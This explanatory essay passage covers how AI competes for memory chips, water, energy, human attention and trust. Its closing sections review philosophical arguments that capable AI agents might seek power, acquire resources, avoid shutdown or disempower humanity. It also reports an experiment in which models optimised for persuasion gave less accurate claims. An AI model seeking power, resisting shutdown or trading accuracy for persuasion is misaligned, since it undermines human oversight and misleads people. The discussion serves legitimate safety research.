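AI has taken memory chips from phones and computers to a far greater extent than it has taken electricity from other users. Phones, computers and data centers all need DRAM, the working memory that a device uses while it runs, and NAND, which keeps data when the power is off. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, an advanced form of DRAM. As AI companies ordered more high-bandwidth memory, manufacturers switched production away from ordinary memory. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, described the shortage as unprecedented.

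A year later, AI orders and long-term supply agreements take up about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to the IDC forecast that Gangwar (2026) describes in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. With a at one-half, the inequality means that if AI's use of memory grows by 40% in a year, total supply has to grow by 20% just to leave other buyers with what they had.

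The supply of memory chips has not kept up with demand. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that phone makers' memory costs rose by about 350% in a year. Phone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 22% lower than a year earlier, the largest such fall on record. People who build their own computers pay the higher price directly. In *AI keeps consumer prices high in 'RAMaggedon' chip crunch* (2026), a Hong Kong dealer said that the price of 16 gigabytes of memory had risen from between HK$300 and HK$400 to HK$1,500.

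IDC expects the losses to continue in 2027. The table combines IDC figures reported by Gangwar and by Faisal (2026) in *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*.

| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | about $455 | $586 | $682 |
| Personal computers shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

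People who buy cheap phones lose the most. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Part of that drop comes from price increases that push the same phones above $200, but total shipments are falling too. Apple sells mainly expensive phones, and its shipments should fall only 2.8% in 2027, while Android shipments fall 15.8%.

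A measure based on money would miss this loss. IDC expects revenue from phones to rise by 1.9% in 2027, because higher prices more than make up for the fall in the number sold. The fall in shipments doesn't mean that over 300 million people will have no phone, since many will keep their old one for longer, but people buying their first phone have no old one to keep.

Competition for memory chips is the closest present-day match to the exchange step in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof. Memory makers have limited factory capacity, and AI companies pay more for what it produces. The makers don't want fewer people to have phones, but a poor buyer's need for a phone affects their decisions only through what that buyer can pay.

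The shortage differs from the model in that high prices also give manufacturers a reason to add capacity, which enlarges the feasible set. Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix and Chinese firms are all doing so. But IDC doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028, and much of the new capacity will go to AI and other servers first. IDC also doesn't expect phone shipments to recover fully by 2030. Memory prices are rising more slowly than in early 2026, but that slowdown doesn't make cheap phones available again.

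### Land and water

Data centers take up little land for the power they use. The IEA expects that by 2027 a rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Generating a data center's power can take much more land than the data center itself.

Solar farms would need roughly 9,500 square kilometers to supply all 950 TWh that the IEA forecast for data centers in 2030. That is about the area of Cyprus and less than a thousandth of the world's cropland. The estimate uses Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure of 10⁷ joules of sunlight per square meter per day, or about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. It assumes that panels convert a fifth of this energy and cover half of the ground, so each square meter of the site yields about 100 kilowatt-hours a year. The actual area will be smaller, since data centers also run on gas and nuclear power.

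Data centers use water mainly for cooling, both on site and at the power plants that supply them. Li and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, used about 700,000 liters of fresh water. That would cover one hectare of farmland to a depth of 7 centimeters, and an irrigated crop usually needs several times as much in a season. Newer models take far more computation to train, and everyday use adds to the total, so the GPT-3 figure is a poor measure of how much water AI uses now. Still, a single training run is a minor use of water compared with farming, which accounts for about 70% of the fresh water people withdraw worldwide.

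Despite these comparisons, a data center can still cause a water shortage in a dry valley. Suppose a river can supply 100 units of water a year, of which farms use 80 and a town uses 15. A data center that needs 10 units would leave the valley 5 units short, however much rain falls elsewhere. The farms, the town or the data center would have to use less, or someone would have to pay for a pipeline to bring in more.

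The data center could also switch to a cooling system that uses less water, but such systems generally need more electricity. Trading one resource for another in this way can create competition between uses that were previously independent. The switch protects the farms if the region has plenty of power, but if power is also short, it only moves the conflict from water to electricity. The IEA reports that communities are increasingly resisting new data centers over prices and the environment, and this resistance can make a developer choose a better site or pay for the extra supply.

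### The limit on waste heat

Building more power plants can ease an electricity shortage, but people can use only so much energy on Earth without overheating it. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and the planet can shed that heat only by radiating it into space.

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and, at a steady temperature, radiates the same amount. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so to radiate 1% more, Earth's absolute temperature has to rise by about a quarter of 1%. The average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin (15°C), so waste heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight would warm the planet by roughly 0.7 K. This estimate leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapor in the air, which would probably increase the warming.

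That much waste heat is about 67 times humanity's present energy use and about 22,000 times what data centers use, so the limit is irrelevant to this decade's disputes over electricity bills. But if data centers' consumption kept growing by 17% a year, as it did in 2025, it would reach this level in about 64 years. Another 15 years of that growth would bring it to 10% of the absorbed sunlight, which would warm the planet by about 7 K.

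Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway, but they need land. At the yield in the earlier calculation, supplying 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 1% of the absorbed sunlight, would require solar farms on about 70% of the world's land. Collecting the energy in space would avoid both problems only if the computers were in space too, since any energy sent down to Earth would end up as heat here.

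## Human attention, time and trust as contested resources

Waste heat won't limit what people can do for decades, but time already does. AI can use more electricity without leaving less for others if supply grows fast enough. A person's day, however, stays at 24 hours no matter how rich the world becomes, so whatever takes up more of it leaves less for everything else. A growing population adds hours, but it also adds children, patients and friends who need other people's time.

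Having a fixed number of hours in the day doesn't put people on the Pareto frontier. An hour can serve two purposes, as when someone listens to the radio while cooking. Some hours serve hardly any purpose, and a person who spends an hour on videos they don't enjoy could spend it with a friend and lose nothing. People can also divide the day differently as they grow richer. Factory workers in Western Europe did this when their working week roughly halved.

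In his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, compared information to rabbits. Rabbits use up lettuce, so a world with many rabbits is short of it. Information uses up attention in much the same way, and Simon concluded that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2015).

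He also said that a computer relieves the shortage only if it takes in more of the information that people would otherwise have to read than it puts out. Suppose an office worker gets 100 messages a day and spends a minute on each. An AI assistant that turns them into a ten-minute summary saves 90 minutes. If the senders then use AI to write ten times as many messages, and the summary grows in proportion, the worker spends 100 minutes reading it, as long as the original messages took.

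### Hours taken back from social media

Several experiments have paid people to leave social media and recorded what they did instead. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About 61% wanted less than $102, and the experimenters paid a random subset of this group to deactivate.

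Deactivation freed about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone, more time with family and friends, and less time on other social media. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also knew less about the news and held less polarized political views.

The small gain from leaving Facebook suggests that there was some slack in how people spent their day. If they had already been using their time as well as possible by their own standards, losing Facebook could only have made them worse off. But they also lost some knowledge of the news. A much larger experiment before the 2020 election found smaller gains in emotional state: 0.06 standard deviations from leaving Facebook and 0.04 from leaving Instagram.

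Some of the slack in people's time can be used only if they act together. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok for four weeks. The average student wanted $59 to leave while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for all the students, themselves included, to leave. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. Judging by these answers, most students would have been better off with the hours back, yet each had a reason to stay as long as the others did. They could all gain without needing more time, but nobody is in a position to make the agreement this requires.

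Feeds also have a limited number of places at the top, and what a company puts there depends on its objective. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for each user with the most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as likes and replies. Of the political tweets it chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed.

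Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall to the chronological feed, but they didn't prefer its political tweets. Engagement was therefore a usable proxy for most of the feed but a poor one for politics, much as it is for the recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but the new feed may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Only a few tweets can be at the top, so even a better objective has to leave something out, but it can at least leave out what people value less.

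None of this proves that screens take time from friends over the years in which habits form. *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem* (Hales) followed 653 teenagers for three years and found that early social media use was not associated with less time spent with friends, and that among girls it was associated with higher self-esteem. Teenagers choose how much to use social media, so the study is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment, but the experiments cover only a few weeks.

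### Chatbots and time with other people

Chatbots could free up time for people to spend together, or replace some of that time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

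Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, about enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Their average time spent socializing did not rise significantly more than the one-day group's, though the gap widened as the days passed. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group.

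About four in five of these people had used AI for social purposes at least occasionally, but company was rarely their main reason for using ChatGPT. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in their conversations, and 84% of participants used it most often for productivity. Zhao and colleagues think that AI had replaced the occasions when people ask each other for help. Without it, some participants asked relatives for recipes or worked out ideas with colleagues. People get company as a by-product of such requests, and they lose it when they get a faster answer from a machine instead.

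However, only 7.7% of the written answers explicitly described turning to people instead of AI, and 42% reported little or no change in social life. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, but correcting for this gave similar results. The effect is probably real but small, and two weeks without AI may feel different from a life without it.

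Two earlier experiments gave people a chatbot instead of taking one away. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Because both groups had the same daily minimum, the comparison can show whether a chatbot does more good or harm than another pastime of the same length, but not whether it takes time from friends.

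Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or in one of two voices, on personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Those who spent more time with it each day ended up lonelier and socialized less, even after allowing for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants decided how long to talk, so people whose social lives were getting worse may have talked to it more. Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so the study also can't show what would have happened without one.

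*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed chatbot users over time to study how chatbot use might affect their well-being. People who used companions more intensively had less in-person contact and lower well-being. Reduced contact accounted for little of the association with well-being, about 0.02 of 0.13 in standardized units. Displaced in-person contact therefore seems to explain only a small part of any harm companions do, unless the surveys measured it badly.

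In Gallup's survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led young people to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else caused both.

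About 93% still had at least one strong in-person friendship, so companions have clearly not replaced friends for most young people, though a person can keep a close friend while seeing them less often. Six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and they rated scrolling about as helpful as others rated time with a friend. People can also scroll at any hour, without needing a friend to be free.

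### The attention of people who check things

AI has made it much faster to write a bug report or a scientific paper, but the people who judge them have no more time than before. The project behind curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the rewards in January 2026 after a flood of reports that people had written with AI and apparently not checked. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

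Stenberg has said that each report occupies three or four people, sometimes for hours. If three people spend an hour each, the team spends 20 hours for every real flaw when 15% of reports are real, and 60 hours when 5% are. The senders lose almost nothing when a report is wrong, so they have little reason to stop. They were hoping for a reward, and their objective omitted the maintainers' time, which nobody set out to use up.

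The same technology can help when someone checks its output first. In 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to search curl's code and sent Stenberg a list of suspected problems, which led to about 50 fixes. The tools passed Simon's test because they took in a great deal of code and put out a short list worth reading. But even accurate reports create work, because someone has to fix each flaw. As AI finds more real flaws, it will save maintainers time only if it also writes fixes they can accept without much review.

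Journal editors face a similar increase. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers who started using language models then posted 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. It also found that sophisticated writing, once a sign of a better paper, was a sign of a worse one among papers written with AI. Editors therefore have more manuscripts to sort and have lost a quick way of guessing which ones deserve a reviewer's time.

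Mathematicians report the same pressure. In 정's *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (2026), a Korean news article, Sang-il Oum of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science describes a growing number of papers by people without mathematical training who used a language model to find a counterexample to a small problem. He says they often don't understand the result, and that the papers are unpleasant to read. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's committee on publishing, says that AI offers "fantastic possibilities" as a research assistant, but that by far the larger part of what is going on is a mess.

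Reviewers can use AI too. In 2025, the organizers of a large machine learning conference ran a randomized experiment on more than 20,000 reviews, in which an AI system pointed out vague or mistaken comments to the reviewers. About 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer and more specific, and discussions with authors also grew longer. The tool improved the reviews by getting people to spend more attention on them, which may be a good use of attention but doesn't relieve the shortage.

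### Proofs and understanding

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI reaching a target much faster than people can absorb the results. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that a model the company began training on August 28, 2026 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by September 21. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October the company released 722 papers, which it organized into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

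*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each of its 372 results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or about 1,100 hours in total. If one expert needed a 40-hour week to understand each result properly, all 372 would take almost 15,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. Mathematicians can easily find that much time between them, but they would struggle if such a release came every month and every result needed a seminar, a simpler proof and a place in the textbooks.

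Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying. The signers think that producing verdicts of true or false ever faster "could destroy fertile ground".

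People searching for proofs gained understanding as a by-product, even when the search failed. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but noticed a pattern in the differences between successive powers. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those numbers differ by 2. For cubes, the differences become a constant 6 after one more step. When his teachers came to the topic, he already understood it. A child who asked an AI system for the answer would have learned whether the theorem is true, but might never have looked at the differences.

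The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar comparison in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026). People who went to a library for one book used to find a better one beside it on the shelf. People who search online find the book they wanted faster, but they don't come across the better one. Gans points out that people have largely stopped browsing shelves, and few seem to miss it enough to go back.

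A machine's proof takes up no mathematician's time until someone reads it, whereas scrolling a feed takes up the user's time immediately. Machine proofs therefore may not take anything from understanding, and AI could free the years that people now spend looking for proofs. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that machine proofs will force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding. He says mathematicians have always built on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that no individual can absorb everything in the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages.

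Whether mathematicians spend the freed years on understanding depends on who funds that time. Universities have mostly rewarded them for proving new theorems. If machines can do that for a few hundred dollars per theorem, a department that still counts theorems has little reason to employ people who explain them. In the second reply published by Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan blames the field for this. He argues that mathematicians spent decades building institutions that reward output, so they can hardly blame machines for producing it efficiently.

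Changing the rewards could help. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" academic credit on the scale once reserved for solving open problems. This would update the proxy after the old one stopped working, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. The new proxy may also stop working, because AI systems already write explanations and a committee can't easily tell whether an elegant one has improved anyone's understanding.

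Mathematicians also disagree about whether solving problems is a proxy for understanding or the reverse. Gowers agrees with much of the medalists' statement but refused to sign it, partly because some mathematicians, himself included, value understanding mainly as a means of solving problems. For them, a solved problem is closer to the goal. They may still lose the pleasure of solving it themselves, which neither side counts as part of the goal.

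The risk to students seems more serious than the risk to established researchers, who can choose to read an AI proof slowly. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, told 정 that exercises which once forced beginners to try several approaches now come with a single easy answer. Students who skip that work save hours, but nobody yet knows how much understanding they lose. So far the evidence on both sides is mathematicians' own experience. A study that followed students with and without AI through several years of training would be more useful than further declarations.

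### Where the saved hours go

AI saves time at work. Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks such as press releases and reports. Those given ChatGPT finished about 40% faster, and evaluators rated their work 18% better. Speed and quality rose together, as they would for workers who were far from the point where improving one requires sacrificing the other.

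Savings over a whole working week have been smaller. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations such as accounting, teaching and software development, and linked their answers to official records. Users of AI chatbots said they saved about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week. More than 80% used the saved time for other work tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. The records showed no detectable change in hours or pay.

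The surveys date from 2023 and 2024. Today's AI agents can finish tasks that would have taken the surveyed workers days, so the time savings are surely larger now. It is less clear that workers have begun to keep the time they save, since employers still set most working hours.

In the ChatGPT experiment by Zhao and colleagues, users who lost access to AI worked the same hours as before and saw more people. If AI had been giving them free time, losing access should have lengthened their working day or left them less time for friends. They may have got less done in the same hours, which the experimenters did not measure. Or they may have been spending the time AI saved them on their screens, which would fit the 9% of written answers that mentioned more free time or fewer distractions.

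*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study of American time diaries, found that people in occupations more exposed to AI came to work longer hours and have less leisure. When an hour of work produces more, both the worker and the employer have a reason to want more hours. The study can't establish that AI caused the change, because the occupations it compares differ in many other ways. But the finding fits the history of the working week, which shortened most sharply when governments passed laws limiting it.

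People can therefore use an hour that AI saves for anything they value, but in most workplaces it goes toward the employer's target first.

### Trust and the market for lemons

People save attention by trusting each other. A doctor who trusts a journal can act on its findings without repeating the experiment, and a shopper who trusts a brand doesn't have to test its kettles. Honest dealing builds trust over time, and cheating depletes it. When trust runs low, checking takes up hours that people could have spent on something else.

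The economist George Akerlof showed how quickly trust can run out in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after the slang for bad used cars. Suppose owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10,000, and buyers would value each car at one and a half times as much. Only the owners know how good their cars are.

At a price of $8,000, only people whose cars are worth less than $8,000 to them will sell. Those cars are worth $4,000 to their owners on average and $6,000 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $8,000. If the price drops to $6,000, the owners of the better cars won't sell, and the average remaining car is worth only $4,500 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no one trades, even though each car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

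In Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'," bad used cars cause a loss by making buyers doubtful, not by using up anything that good cars need. That doubt leaves everyone with less than the available resources allow. A seller who passes off a bad car collects the whole price but bears only a little of the damage, because buyers become warier of all sellers. Trust can therefore disappear even when there are plenty of resources to supply every good. Unlike time, it can also grow without taking anything from anyone. Akerlof mentions guarantees, brand names and licenses as ways to restore it.

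AI weakens signs of quality that worked because they took effort to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied job applications on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short projects. Before language models, employers would pay noticeably more for a worker whose application addressed the details of the job. Afterwards they wouldn't, since anyone could produce such an application in seconds. In the economists' model, fitted to the earlier data, when employers could learn nothing from written applications, they hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

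AI can also supply guarantees. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof, and according to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate. A reader can then rely on the proof without following it. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, but this takes much less time than checking hundreds of pages. Few other kinds of work have a comparable check. For example, no program can certify that a job applicant is conscientious or that a photograph matches its caption.

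### Whether fakes lower belief in what is true

Realistic fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them. Once people know that anyone can fake a recording, a guilty person can dismiss a real one as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend", and it harms everyone who depends on recordings as evidence.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely denying a scandal, using five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a statement from the politician calling the story false. The denial won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but it made little difference when they had watched a video. People still seem to have treated video as hard to fake at the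 time. Video generators have improved greatly since then, so video evidence may no longer blunt the effect of such denials.

Fakes also spread doubt even when no liar exploits them. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a video in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. Few were fooled, but more became unsure what to believe, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. Warnings can have the same effect. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that telling voters about deepfakes didn't help them spot manipulated videos but made them more likely to disbelieve real ones.

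Doubt may still lead people to better sources. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung to show randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Those readers then trusted all news less, including the newspaper's own. Yet they visited its site 2.5% more often in the following days, and about a third fewer of them canceled their subscriptions over five months. When fakes are common, a source that checks its pictures becomes more valuable, which gives publishers a reason to invest in being trustworthy. Readers who can't pay for such a source don't benefit.

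AI has also made people's beliefs more accurate. For *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory and had them discuss it with a language model that responded to the specific evidence they gave. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated over 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true. Few human experts would have the patience to hold thousands of such conversations, so AI supplied a kind of attention that people were short of.

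In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, with persuasion as the only goal. The most effective methods got the models to pack their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The goal omitted accuracy, and some accuracy was lost even though no shortage of electricity, chips or hours forced the tradeoff.

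## How far capable agents go in acquiring resources

So far, people and companies have decided how much electricity, memory and attention AI uses. Omohundro and Bostrom expect capable AI systems to acquire resources on their own initiative, because resources help with almost any goal. But people pass up many things that would be useful to them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

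### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. Goal realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit adds that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but most of the usual reasons support only the first.

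Thorstad is sure that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An AI system with several values might likewise stop well short of taking everything it could use.

The comparison works only if AI systems have such values and give them enough weight. Thorstad thinks training on vast amounts of human writing makes this more likely. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. The answer shows that the model could recognize what its stated aim left out, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave with a budget, tools and a deadline.

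Benson-Tilsen and Soares can reply with their Theorem 3, which also covers agents that care a little about the places they take resources from. Suppose robbing a bank lowers an agent's utility by 5 units and each million dollars raises it by 1. The agent will rob a bank only if it can take more than $5 million. A fixed aversion to robbery therefore protects people only when the potential gain is small, and a superintelligent system might have very large gains within reach.

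Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, answers that almost everyone sometimes moves resources from one place to another, and that the theorem gives no reason to expect transfers large enough to disempower humanity. He suggests that designers could give great weight to the place where people live, cap the utility an agent gets from resources so that no gain outweighs the harm, or rule out some acts. The agent could also estimate γ, the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's value by γ or γ².

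Suppose a harmless act is worth 50 and has a γ of 1, while a catastrophic act is worth 1,000 and has a γ of 0.01. Multiplying by γ reduces the catastrophic act's score to 10, so the agent chooses the harmless one. But if the catastrophic act is worth a million, it scores 10,000, or 100 with γ², so the agent chooses it. Thorstad also suggests ignoring any act whose γ falls below some threshold, which works however much the act is worth, but only if the estimates of γ are accurate. An optimizer that searches widely for high-scoring acts will tend to find the ones whose γ it has overestimated, which makes the estimate another proxy. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't establish catastrophe, but his remedies have to work under the kind of optimization that makes other proxies fail.

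### Counting the goals that favor more options

Some researchers have tried to predict what agents will do without assuming what their goals are. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and proves that in many environments keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor with two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to a hall with three rooms, any of which the robot can stay in forever. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states. In 18 of them, the highest reward is in one of the rooms, so the robot does best by entering the hall. The count is the same for any four different rewards.

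Roughly, the general theorem is that if one choice lets an agent reach a copy of everything it could reach through another choice, and possibly more, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the first choice as favor the second. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the result to many agents that don't act optimally. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

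Thorstad objects that the count depends on how one divides the possibilities. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. In the corridor example, the shutdown door could lead to nine states in which the robot counts sheep forever, each with a different flock. Nine of the twelve final states would then be behind that door, so three-quarters of the arrangements would favor counting sheep. If robots would behave this way, designers could make them safe by adding flocks. If adding flocks would not change their behavior, because one flock is much like another, counting states is a poor way to predict whether robots would avoid shutdown.

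Thorstad also denies that rearranged reward functions describe what training might easily have produced. He places a positive value on helping an old lady across the street and a strongly negative value on robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but he couldn't easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the share of rearrangements that favor crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

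These objections seem decisive against using the theorem to estimate how likely a trained system is to seek power. But a robot still can't finish a task after someone shuts it down, which is a simpler reason to expect some of the same behavior. That reason comes from the task people gave the robot, and it explains why the robot might avoid an interruption, but not why it would take over the building.

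### Agents with unknown desires

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and asks what we could still predict about its choices. He finds that random desires are equally likely to favor either of two options. With more options or a series of decisions, he finds that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires and acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias toward acquiring resources. The bias toward preserving desires is also open to dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

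One of Gallow's examples offers an agent a different prize each day. It can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be its favorite, the agent has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. A bias toward more choices can also lead an agent into danger. In another example, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. When a critic asked about a plan that offered more choices but left more to chance, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

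Gallow's model assumes that how much an agent likes one possible world reveals nothing about how much it likes another. But real goals usually make similar worlds similarly appealing. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one, and more steel would help it make the extra paperclip. His result is therefore strong against arguments that start from complete ignorance of an agent's goals, but weaker against arguments about goals that companies train for, such as making money.

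In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds more truth in the idea of convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If a position widens that range in every direction, any agent that maximizes expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer it and accept at least a small risk to reach it. Extra money or energy might come close to widening the range in this way.

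Most real choices give an agent more control over outcomes in some ways and less in others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and one position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another position lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, while an agent that wants only to bring one about prefers the second. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

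The prediction becomes firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome. Suppose the agent values such power at 0.9, a failed attempt at 0, and not trying at 0.3. The attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in three. If the agent values not trying at 0.8, the chance must be above 89%. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for absolute power and pursuing power is risky.

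One agent's power also needn't reduce another's. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. One agent's power limits another's when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

### What AI agents do when they share

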